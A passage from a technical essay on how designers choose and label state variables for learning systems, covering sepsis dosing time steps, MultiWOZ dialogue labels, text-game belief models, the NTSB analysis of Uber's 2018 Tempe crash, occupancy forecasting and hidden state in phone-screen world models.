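Dividing time into steps also merges different treatments. In Sun and Tang's setup, the action for each four-hour step combines the total volume of fluid with the highest vasopressor dose, each on a five-level scale, giving 25 possible actions. The second-highest fluid level covers anything from one litre to just under two. A litre given in the first twenty minutes counts the same as a litre given over the whole four hours, and a brief peak of vasopressor counts the same as four hours at that dose. A recommendation to give "fluid level 3" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as an instruction to bring total cholesterol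 to medium.

Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's body. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues varied the input variables, step length, reward, network design and random seed of one sepsis system. They found that these choices, including a move from four-hour to one-hour steps, could change the learned policy significantly. Because the random seed also had an effect, two state definitions can lead to different recommendations partly by chance.

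Sun and Tang ran the first controlled comparison of time steps they knew of, testing one, two, four and eight hours. They used records of 18,377 intensive-care stays, 5.9% of which ended in death. Each step had 33 features that change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and five that stay fixed. They defined states by training a recurrent network rather than by clustering patients. The network compressed each history into 128 numbers, from which it could reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. They assume that these numbers, called an approximate information state, are sufficient and use them in place of the patient's true state. No doctor could check the numbers, so this kind of state is more useful for performance than for oversight.

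The network's prediction error rose from 0.23 with one-hour steps to 0.44 with eight-hour steps. Predicting eight hours ahead is a harder task, as Sun and Tang acknowledge, so the increase doesn't show that short steps give a better state.

Sun and Tang then learned a dosing policy for each step length and estimated how patients would have fared under it, giving more weight to recorded stays in which the doctors had acted as the policy would. Survival earned 100 points and death earned none, so a score can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors scored 94.1. To compare policies fairly, they converted each policy's doses between step lengths and scored every policy on all four versions of the data. On one-hour data, the policies trained with one-hour and two-hour steps scored 95.8 and 96.3, and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3. On four-hour data, all four policies scored between 94.4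 and 94.9.

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable policies overall, but the evidence is fairly weak. The conclusion holds when their method uses a fixed estimate of how doctors behave, but with a neural-network estimate the pattern was different and the results were less stable. The confidence intervals also overlap, at 93.5 to 97.9 for the one-hour policy on one-hour data and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy.

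Finer time steps may produce a better policy, but they also make it harder to evaluate. An 80-hour record contains 80 one-hour decisions but ten eight-hour ones, and each extra decision is another chance for the policy to differ from what the doctors did. After weighting, the one-hour policy's score on one-hour data is based on the equivalent of about 48 stays, from a test set of roughly 2,750. On eight-hour data, every policy's score is based on the equivalent of over 300 stays.

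In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026), Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha tested how much their dosing policy relied on each patient variable by shuffling the values of one variable at a time. Systolic blood pressure, the acidity of arterial blood, sodium and a measure of clotting were among the most influential. Shuffling can rank only the variables the policy already uses, so it cannot reveal a missing one that would have changed the doses.

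## Writing the variable list and finding labels for it

The sepsis researchers could build states only from measurements that hospitals had already recorded. Designers who write a schema by hand face a similar limit, because every variable they supervise needs a source of labels. They often choose the variables and the source of labels together, and they tend to drop variables that no source can label.

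### A schema copied from a database

Dialogue researchers supervised beliefs about an unlogged state long before language models could hold a conversation. A program that books restaurants must track what its user wants, which it can only infer from what the user types. In *dialogue state tracking*, researchers represent what the user wants as "slots", such as price range and area, and train a tracker to predict each slot's value after every turn. They call these predictions a belief state.

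The best-known dataset is *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), which contains 10,438 written conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker played a tourist with a list of goals. The other played a clerk, who entered the tourist's wishes in a web form to search a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and so on. The contents of the form became the belief-state label, so the clerk labeled the conversation by filling in the form.

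This saved effort, but it also determined the schema. Budzianowski and colleagues describe their list of slots as a structured representation of the database behind the form. A hotel has slots for its stars, parking and internet access because the clerk could search by them. There is no slot for whether a restaurant is quiet, so when a tourist asks for a quiet one, the belief state omits the request.

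The usual score, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns in which the tracker gets every slot right, so it can be low even when accuracy on each slot is high. On restaurant conversations, one tracker in *Large-Scale Multi-Domain Belief Tracking with Knowledge Sharing* (2018) got food right 85% of the time, price range 94% and area 86%, but all three only 64% of the time.

### Relabeling MultiWOZ

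The clerks made many mistakes. For *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had new annotators go through the conversations, and their corrections changed the labels in 40% of turns. The most common change, made 6,279 times, filled an empty slot with "dontcare", the value for a user who has no preference. In version 2.2, Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) fixed errors in a further 17.3% of utterances. For *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) spent a month checking version 2.1's validation and test sets themselves, and changed the labels in 41% of turns even though annotators had already corrected them once.

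These percentages make the labels look worse than they were. The validation and test sets have 30 slots, most of them empty at any given turn, and Ye and colleagues changed only about 2% of slot values. But joint goal accuracy counts a turn as wrong if any slot is wrong. With the new labels, the per-slot accuracy of the STAR tracker rose from 97.6% to 98.9%, while its joint accuracy rose from 56.4% to 73.6%. The training labels had not changed, so most of that 17-point rise was probably due to errors in the original test labels.

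Some corrections fixed simple mistakes, such as "Portugese" for "Portuguese". Others settled questions that the schema had left open, such as whether a train's arrival time becomes part of what the user wants when the user accepts a train that the clerk suggests. Zang and colleagues found that some workers recorded everything the user agreed to, while others recorded only what the user had asked for. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) attributes the inconsistent labels to differing interpretations, which can arise even when annotators try to follow the same rules.

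Better instructions can't resolve every case. The hotel-type slot's values include "hotel" and "guest house", but people often say "hotel" when any place to stay would do. Someone who says the hotel doesn't need internet may want a hotel without it or may not care. Ye and colleagues conclude that turning what users say into slots inevitably loses some information.

In one conversation, a user wants something cheaper than Airbnb and suggests $100 a night. The database records prices only as cheap, moderate or expensive. Zang and colleagues label the price range "unknown", meaning that the schema cannot express the request. The request itself is clear, so this "unknown" is not the uncertainty that a belief state is meant to represent.

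### Slots after language models

Language models can talk to a user and query a database without a separate tracker, but slots are still in use. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling*, turned each domain into a function that the model can call, with the slots as its arguments. The hotel function still accepts only "expensive", "cheap" and "moderate" as price ranges. With this method, GPT-4 got every slot right in 38.7% of turns. It was scored against the version 2.1 labels, so label errors probably account for part of the shortfall.

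Researchers also use the slots to study models that act directly from the conversation. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) trained probes on eight language models. Just before a model acted, the probes detected fairly well which slots were in use, with F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81 (1 is perfect). They identified a slot's exact value only 18% to 31% of the time, compared with at least 96% at the point where the user had mentioned it. When given the slot's name, the probes recovered the value 62% to 94% of the time. The models may therefore look up a value when they need it instead of keeping a completed form in their activations.

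Dokme and Heck used the slot probes to correct the models' database queries, without reconstructing a full belief state. On held-out MultiWOZ conversations, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62%, and task success rose from 27% to 37%. So a list of slots can help correct a model that doesn't organize its own information as a list. *SKILL.state* (2026) instead discards the transcript, so the agent has to work from the written state.

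### Agent-BRACE: beliefs as sentences

The slots of MultiWOZ describe one user's wishes, but an agent exploring a building needs beliefs about rooms, doors and objects that it may not know exist. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) let a language model write such beliefs as sentences. Their agents play text games generated by the program TextWorld, reading descriptions of rooms and typing commands.

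The agent consists of a belief model and a policy model. After each observation, the belief model rewrites its list of beliefs, using the goal, its previous list and the new observation. The policy model then chooses an action based on the goal, the new list and the observation, without access to the rest of the history.

The belief model must cover five dimensions: where the agent is, how the rooms connect, the states of the objects it has seen, what it is carrying, and its progress towards each sub-goal. The model writes one sentence per fact within these dimensions, and each sentence must contain one of seven certainty words: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. For example, it might write that a cookbook's location is unknown.

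Training starts with example beliefs written by a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, which teach the format. Reinforcement learning then trains both models together. The policy model earns a reward only for winning the game, while the belief model's reward is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{tracking}} + r_{\text{correctness}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{success}}).$$

A badly formatted list receives no reward. The diversity reward encourages an even spread of certainty words, and the success reward depends on whether the agent wins. Another language model judges the other two rewards. For the tracking reward, it compares the old list, the new observation and the new list. The score is the share of new facts that the belief model added correctly, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date.

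To score correctness, the judge compares each claim with the game's true state, which TextWorld supplies. A correct claim scores 1, a true claim with a badly chosen certainty word scores 0.5, and a false claim scores 0. The reward is the average over claims that can be checked against the true state. The labels therefore still come from a simulator's log, even though the agent writes its beliefs in ordinary language. Claims about anything outside the log don't affect the average, so this reward doesn't encourage the belief model to make them.

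Another weakness of the scoring is that the judge is told to ignore the certainty word when the underlying claim is false. Suppose the agent has no idea which of four cupboards holds the mug and writes, for each one, that the mug is possibly there. That is the right belief, but three of the four claims are false, so a judge that follows the instructions literally would give it 1/4. A false claim would score 0 even if the agent called it "doubtful". A cross-entropy loss against the log is lowest at the correct probabilities, but this reward is not guaranteed to be highest there.

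The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, are percentages of games won. Singh, Khan and colleagues trained on Quest, where the agent must find keys and collect a target object, and used Treasure and Cooking only for testing.

| Version | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| Without example beliefs or the game-specific prompt | 79.0 | 74.0 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
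| Without the judge's two rewards | 72.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| Reinforcement learning from the full history, no written beliefs | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

Agent-BRACE beat the agent without written beliefs by 5.3 points on average, and by 14.5 points with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. But removing what the paper calls belief supervision lowered performance by ten points, leaving the agent below the one without written beliefs. The main text calls this "only a minor drop" in one place and a moderate one in another. The test removed the example beliefs and the list of required dimensions together, so we can't tell how much the list contributed. It also didn't remove all belief supervision in the usual sense, because the judge still scored beliefs against the true state.

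Removing the judge's rewards lowered success on Quest by 16 points but raised it on Cooking by 13. Rewarding accurate beliefs may have improved results on the training game but worsened them on a game with a different structure, though differences between training runs could also explain some of this.

The paper also overstates how well the certainty words match the facts. It converts each word to a probability and calculates the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and an agent that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The paper says Agent-BRACE stays well below 0.25 throughout, but by its own figures the score starts at 0.40 and falls to about 0.28, which is still worse than always answering 0.5.

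The conversion may be part of the cause, because it gives "unknown" a probability of 0, as though the agent were sure the claim was false. In the early steps, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true, and each of those received the maximum penalty of 1. A probability of 0.5 would have reduced the penalty to 0.25. The strongest words were more reliable. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true.

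### Writing the belief update by hand

If a trained belief model does badly, the cause could be the schema or the training. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by writing the whole belief model by hand. They wanted to know whether accurate beliefs help an agent before working out how to learn them.

One of their three test environments is ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. Their schema records whether each container is open, whether the agent has searched it and what it holds. It also records whether each object is clean, heated or cooled, along with the agent's location and inventory. The schema keeps a probability distribution only for the location of the object the agent needs. This distribution starts uniform over the places where the game's rules allow that object, and the program then updates it as in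 the four-cupboard example. The agent can query where the mug is without using up a turn.

Kumar and colleagues tested three language models, each with two ways of prompting. Combining belief queries with a check on whether a proposed action was possible helped in every case. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained little where it already solved nearly everything, but access to beliefs helped it substantially in BabyAI, a grid world it had not mastered.

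Kumar and colleagues also compared the belief model with a version that kept a record of everything the agent had seen but didn't represent where unseen objects might be. The full version consistently did better in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a game of simple science experiments. They credit the representation of uncertainty, but the full version also had access to the game's rules about where objects can start, and no such rules exist for a real household. In one ALFWorld game, Sonnet had to find an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the belief model, it used up its turns searching, including in places where the game never puts eggs. With the belief model, it received only the permitted places and found the egg.

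A separate experiment offers better evidence that the probabilities themselves help. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were more likely to start in some places than in others. Agents that received the probabilities succeeded in fewer steps than agents that received only an unordered list of possible places, although both had similar success rates by the end.

### What each source of labels can reach

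Kumar and colleagues knew the rules of their games, and Singh, Khan and colleagues had the true state. A designer working without a simulator must get labels from another source.

| Source of labels | What it can reach | What it misses in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Things that a recording shows and people can name | A mug behind a closed door |
| Model judge without a log | Contradictions between beliefs and observations | Whether a belief about an unseen mug is true |
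| Extra sensors during training | The physical quantities they measure | Who owns the mug |
| Pretrained vision model | Named features visible in an image | The inside of a closed cupboard |
| Hindsight | Hidden facts that later come to light | Searches that end before the mug turns up |

Agent-BRACE's tracking reward, unlike its correctness reward, would still work in a real kitchen, because the judge needs only the beliefs and the new observation.

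An extra sensor used during training can supply labels for something the finished robot can't perceive. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, but an ordinary color camera can't measure temperature. The researchers trained a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next, and used it to train a safety controller. With color images alone, the controller lifted the pan in 15% of trials. They then trained the world model to predict infrared images as well, still giving it only color images as input, and the new controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

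The robot still couldn't tell how hot the wax was. Kim and colleagues estimated that a color image supplied about 22% of the information needed to tell whether the wax was overheating, and the figure was no higher after the infrared training (15%). The new controller often lifted the pan too early, at widely varying temperatures. The infrared labels had probably taught the world model that lifting a pan cools it, which was enough for the controller to learn to lift the pan but not to learn when to lift it.

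A pretrained vision model can label many variables without a new sensor for each. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) show GPT-4.1 an image and ask a yes-or-no question about each feature, such as whether the fridge is open. They use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a belief about that feature, and allow an empty answer when the image doesn't show enough to tell. They use these beliefs for planning, but a designer could also use them as training labels. Planning for several likely states instead of only the most likely one raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% in a block-stacking task and from 70.7% to 80.0% in a grocery task.

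Scoring features separately loses information about how they depend on each other. Azran and Keren treat features as independent and then rule out impossible combinations, such as an object being in two places. Suppose each of four cupboards has a 1/4 chance of holding the mug. If the only rule is that the mug can't be in two cupboards at once, the calculation gives each cupboard a probability of 1/7 and leaves 3/7 for the mug being in none of them. To get the correct 1/4 each, the designer has to know that the mug must be in exactly one cupboard and add that rule.

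Labels assigned in hindsight can record facts that no image showed at the time. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues' robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. They labeled a spill whenever more than five grains were visible afterwards, although the color camera could not see into the bottle beforehand. In the kitchen, finding the mug in cupboard 3 shows where it was throughout the search, provided nobody moved it.

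But hindsight provides labels only for searches that reveal where the mug was. Suppose the robot always opens cupboard 1, then cupboard 2, and then gives up. After it finds cupboard 1 empty, the correct belief gives each of the three remaining cupboards a probability of 1/3. Of the searches that reach this point, however, only those that find the mug in cupboard 2 have a label, so a network trained on them would learn to give cupboard 2 a probability of 1. To avoid this, someone would have to open all four cupboards after a random sample of searches, including failed ones.

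### Whether the label measures the concept

All these sources favor variables that are easy to name and measure. The schemas for Agent-BRACE and for Kumar and colleagues' household consist mostly of locations, containers and the physical condition of objects. Kumar and colleagues assign probabilities only to locations because the games place objects at random and leave little else uncertain. Neither schema records who owns an object or whether someone would mind the agent taking it.

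When a variable is hard to measure, designers often label something close to it. Psychologists call the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept *construct validity*. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "overheated" meant that the wax exceeded a certain average brightness in the infrared image. They could link that brightness to 72°C, so the label has a clear physical meaning. "Clean" is harder to capture, because an annotator watching a video can label visible stains, but a householder may also care about grease or whether the dog has licked the mug.

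Agreement among annotators does not establish construct validity (that the labels measure what they are meant to measure), because people can consistently apply a rule that captures the wrong thing. When five computer science students compared Ye and colleagues' corrections with the older labels, they agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is complete agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The cases where they preferred the older label mainly involved hotel type. The students considered only the conversation up to the point being labeled, while Ye and colleagues had used the whole conversation to work out what the user meant.

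A designer can test a label against what it ought to predict. If the label "clean" matches what the householder means by the word, the householder should rarely rewash a mug labeled clean. A value for cases that fit none of the others also helps, and Zang and colleagues included one for the user with $100 to spend. Without it, an annotator would have to call that request cheap, moderate or expensive, and the dataset would not show that the schema had failed.

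## A missing category in a deployed driving system

A value for cases that fit nowhere else helps only if the rest of the system handles it sensibly. The software in an Uber test car had such a value, "other", when the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, using an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

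### From class to forecast

The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of its class and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

The system generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no explicit goal. The system could use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history.

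The woman was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk, and the car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Tracking history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | None, treated as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | Dropped |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Used |
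| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Dropped at each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Dropped |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Used |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Dropped |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Dropped |

The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

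Her movement was much steadier than these forecasts. She was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which by the NTSB's road measurements begins about 20 feet from the curb, so she was moving at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact, which agrees well with the record. A straight line through two of her positions would have predicted the conflict almost four seconds ahead, without any information about what she was. The car was then 243 feet away and needed about 140 feet to stop within the system's own braking limits.

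This calculation uses clean positions reconstructed afterwards, and a car that braked for every straight-line forecast would also brake for people who were about to stop. But it shows how much information the class-based forecasts lost. Some of the loss came from dropping the tracking history, and the rest came from the goals assigned to each class. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the classification stayed "bicycle" and the system had some history to use, yet it still predicted travel along the left lane because bicycles in a lane usually follow it.

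The NTSB gives two accounts of why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes the failure to the missing crosswalk. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not assign them the goal of crossing midblock, and that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The second account fits the system's rules better, because the rules cover pedestrians away from crosswalks.

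Labeling many more images of people pushing bicycles might have kept her class steady at "pedestrian", and the rule based on measured velocity might then have predicted her path. But the labels would still have come from the same four classes, none of which had the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Better estimates of uncertainty wouldn't have supplied that goal either. If the system had divided its belief among vehicle, bicycle and other, every forecast would still have had her moving along the lane or standing still, not crossing the road. The class "other" violated the earlier conditions for merging states because it merged a walking person with a fallen box, although the two would be in different places a second later.

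People at Uber knew about the missing case. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered them. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### The causes the Board named

The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It does not mention the state description. She was streaming a television show and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

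The Board also named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It listed two further factors, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The Board addressed the state description in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk of its system failing to classify a pedestrian or predict her path. The Board expected a system in development to have such gaps and criticized Uber for having too few other protections. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere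 with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's rules for emergencies were a separate fault. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system correctly forecast a bicycle in the car's path. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After that, the rules allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe. A better schema could have given the car an earlier warning, but these rules would still have delayed and restricted braking when a warning came late.

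After the crash, Uber made crossing midblock a possible goal for pedestrians and had the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also removed the braking delay, left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in the car. When Uber replayed the crash with new software, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, that software also included other changes. The replay therefore can't show how much the new goal or the retained history contributed.

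The new goal covers pedestrians who cross midblock, but the next unlisted behavior would need another new goal. Keeping an object's history is a more general fix, because the object's measured motion then affects the forecast even if its class is wrong.

### Predicting which space will be full

Engineers can go further and leave the class out of the forecast altogether. An *occupancy* representation divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts, for each cell c and future time t,

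$$p_t(c) = P(\text{something fills cell } c \text{ at time } t \mid H),$$

where H is the history of sensor readings. Many versions also predict a velocity for the contents of each cell, often called flow. The planner then avoids paths through cells that are likely to be full. Later lidar readings can supply many of the labels, because they show where the laser light hit something, so nobody has to name the object.

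In Tempe, the cells containing the woman and her bicycle would have had a sideways velocity of nearly 6 feet per second, and changing the label from "vehicle" to "other" would not have erased it. An occupancy forecast might still not have prevented the crash, because a network trained on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything in a lane moves along it, could also have predicted the wrong motion.

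Occupancy omits information that an object's class provides. A child standing at the curb and a trash can both fill a few cells and have zero velocity, but only the child might run into the road. A plastic bag and a rock can fill the same cell, but only the rock is worth swerving to avoid. Using a separate probability for each cell also loses information about which outcomes occur together, as it did for the cupboards. If a cyclist is equally likely to pass a parked car on the left or the right, a planner that treats the two sides as independent calculates a 1/4 chance that both will be clear, when the true chance is zero.

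A road may be physically clear but still be the wrong place to drive. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the lanes may be clear but the car should consider turning around. In spring 2026, Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall notice attributes such incidents to failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Whatever the cause, a designer who supervised only occupancy would have no variable for whether a road is closed.

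The designer also has to choose the cell size and how far ahead to predict, so occupancy is still a schema, though it depends less on names.

### What end-to-end systems still supervise

In many newer driving systems, engineers train the whole path from sensors to planned trajectory together, a method called end-to-end learning. Such a system doesn't strictly need named intermediate variables, but many research systems still supervise them. *GGDriver* (2026) describes how UniAD, a well-known research planner, combines object detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction. Occupancy has thus joined the named variables in UniAD instead of replacing them. An earlier planner from Uber's own group, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes it, used the loss

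$$L = L_{\text{perception}} + \beta L_{\text{planning}},$$

where β sets the weight on planning. This has the same form as the losses used in belief supervision.

Researchers give several reasons for keeping the extra loss. *MAP* (2025) says that early planners that went straight from images to controls were unstable because they lacked intermediate supervision. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites interpretability and robustness. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) uses the predicted map and the predicted motions of other road users as training signals for the planner. The main argument against the extra loss is that labels are expensive, and *World4Drive* (2025) does without manual labels for that reason.

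The case that these labels improve driving is weakening. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that they helped training converge and helped larger models, but that training on planning alone also worked well. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained planners to match the internal features of large pretrained vision models. They tried five such models with a planner called TransFuser. When they also trained it on perception labels, its driving scores with the best and worst vision models differed by only 0.5 points out of 100. Without the labels, the gap was 2.7 points, almost entirely because the worst score fell from 88.8 to 86.4, so the labels mostly helped when the vision model was a poor choice.

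Another of their planners, trained without perception labels, scored 92.3, which was 1.9 points above the best earlier method in their comparison. Human drivers scored 97.9. On an older version of the same benchmark, *DriveZero* (2026) matched the human score of 94.8 without labels for objects, lanes or depth.

That benchmark replays recorded scenes in which other road users don't react to the car. Zhang and colleagues also tested three other planners in a simulator where road users do react. The planner trained without perception labels scored 10.3, while the two trained with them scored 24.8 and 28.6. The three also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the gap. On a harder set of recorded scenes, the same label-free planner scored highest of the three, at 49.2. A planner given the true objects and map instead of camera images scored 56.6, so accurate named variables remain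 useful when a planner can get them.

Even when the labels are removed from training, the evaluation still relies on named variables. The benchmark's score checks for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, running traffic lights and poor lane keeping, and someone had to define each of these.

Waymo's reasons for keeping named variables mostly concern checking and testing. Its system passes learned embeddings (lists of numbers with no assigned meaning) between its parts, and engineers train it end to end. But it also produces explicit objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road map. Waymo says these make it possible to validate the car's decisions while it drives, run realistic simulations efficiently, and provide feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the system still outputting objects and predictions about other road users.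 Waymo does not report how much each use improves safety.

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks each planned trajectory before the car follows it. Such a check also depends on the schema. In Uber's Tempe crash, a checker that relied on the system's own forecasts would have found nothing in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

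## Measuring what the chosen variables leave out about the world

Uber's engineers added the missing goal for pedestrians only after a crash exposed the gap. One way to find such gaps in testing is to measure the prediction deficit, which is the information the history adds about the next observation once the current observation, action and schema are known. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies this idea to smartphones. Two phones can show identical screens but differ in their clipboard text, the folder a file is in, the order of a music queue or the time left on a timer.

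The study tests two world models, Code2World and gWorld, which predict the next screen after a tap or other action so that an agent can compare actions before choosing one. Both models write the next screen as web-page code, and both normally receive only the current screen and the proposed action. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026), which introduced gWorld, treats the current screen as the complete state.

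### The ideal, labeled and recovered states

The ideal state to add to the screen is a predictive state that groups histories only if they end on the same screen. Like other predictive states, it has no names or values, so it cannot be used as a training target.

The researchers therefore write a schema. It records whether a file exists at its old location and at its new one, what text is on the clipboard, and which titles are in a playlist or queue, in order. For a timer, it records whether the timer is active and how many seconds remain. The labels come from records inside the phone's software, not from screenshots. The researchers do not assume that this labeled state equals the ideal one.

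At run time there are no labels, so a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, reads the history of screens and actions and fills in the schema. Its mistakes add to what the schema leaves out.

### A clipboard deficit in bits

Suppose an agent has copied one of four equally likely phone numbers and opened a blank note, and its next action is *paste*. The note looks the same whichever number is on the clipboard, so a forecast from the screen and action has 2 bits of uncertainty. The history shows which number was copied, so a forecast from the history has no uncertainty, and the prediction deficit without a schema is 2 bits.

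The four numbers are two people's home and mobile numbers. A schema that records only whether the clipboard holds text or an image leaves the deficit at 2 bits. A schema that records whose number it is reduces the deficit to 1 bit, and one that records the full text reduces it to zero.

For the general case, let O be the current screen, A the action, O′ the next screen and Z the schema's values. Log loss penalizes a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The lowest average loss a forecaster can achieve is the entropy, Ent, of O′ given what the forecaster sees. If the history determines Z, the best forecast from the schema is worse than the best forecast from the history by

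$$I(H; O' \mid O, Z, A) = \mathrm{Ent}(O' \mid O, Z, A) - \mathrm{Ent}(O' \mid H, A).$$

A real world model q usually does worse than the best forecast from its inputs. The extra loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities p and the model's own. Adding the two gaps gives the study's theorem about the model's average loss L(q):

$$L(q) - \mathrm{Ent}(O' \mid H, A) = \underbrace{I(H; O' \mid O, Z, A)}_{\text{missing from the schema}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(O' \mid O, Z, A)\,\|\,q(O' \mid O, Z, A)\big)}_{\text{failure to use it}}$$

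Three world models can each give every phone number a probability of 1/4, and so lose 2 bits, for different reasons. The first receives only the screen, so its whole loss comes from missing information. The second also receives the person's name, so it loses 1 bit by ignoring the name and 1 bit to information the schema leaves out. The third receives the full text but ignores it, so a better schema would not reduce its loss.

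The deficit is an average over situations, so it can be small even when the chosen variables leave out one that matters a great deal on rare occasions. If the agent pastes in one step out of 20, and nothing else depends on the clipboard, the 2-bit deficit when pasting averages out to 0.1 bits per step.

The theorem also requires that the history determine Z. A simulator's log of the mug's location doesn't meet this condition, so a forecast that uses the log can be more accurate than every forecast from the history. The deficit is then zero because the variable is sufficient, even though the robot may have no way of knowing its value.

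### Eight hundred strict pairs

Because the researchers cannot observe the full probabilities of the next screen in real apps, they construct cases that prove the deficit is above zero for the screen alone, rather than estimate it in bits. In a *strict pair*, two Android runs reach the same screen through different histories and the agent takes the same action in both, but the outcomes differ because the hidden state does. If the two runs are equally likely and their outcomes never overlap, any single forecast for both loses at least 1 bit on average.

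Their benchmark has 200 strict pairs for each of four families of hidden state, built from 25 templates:

- **Files (9 templates).** One run confirms a file move and the other cancels it. Both return to the same empty search box, and the agent types the file's name.
- **Clipboard (5).** The runs copy different text, open the same blank note and paste.
- **Order (5).** The runs add the same songs to a queue in different orders, return to the same player screen and open the queue.
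- **Timers (6).** One run pauses a timer and the other leaves it running. Both go to the same settings screen, wait, and open the notifications.

The researchers confirmed that the two requests in every pair were identical for each world model. They also replayed one pair from each template three times, and all 150 runs had the expected outcome, so chance doesn't explain the differences.

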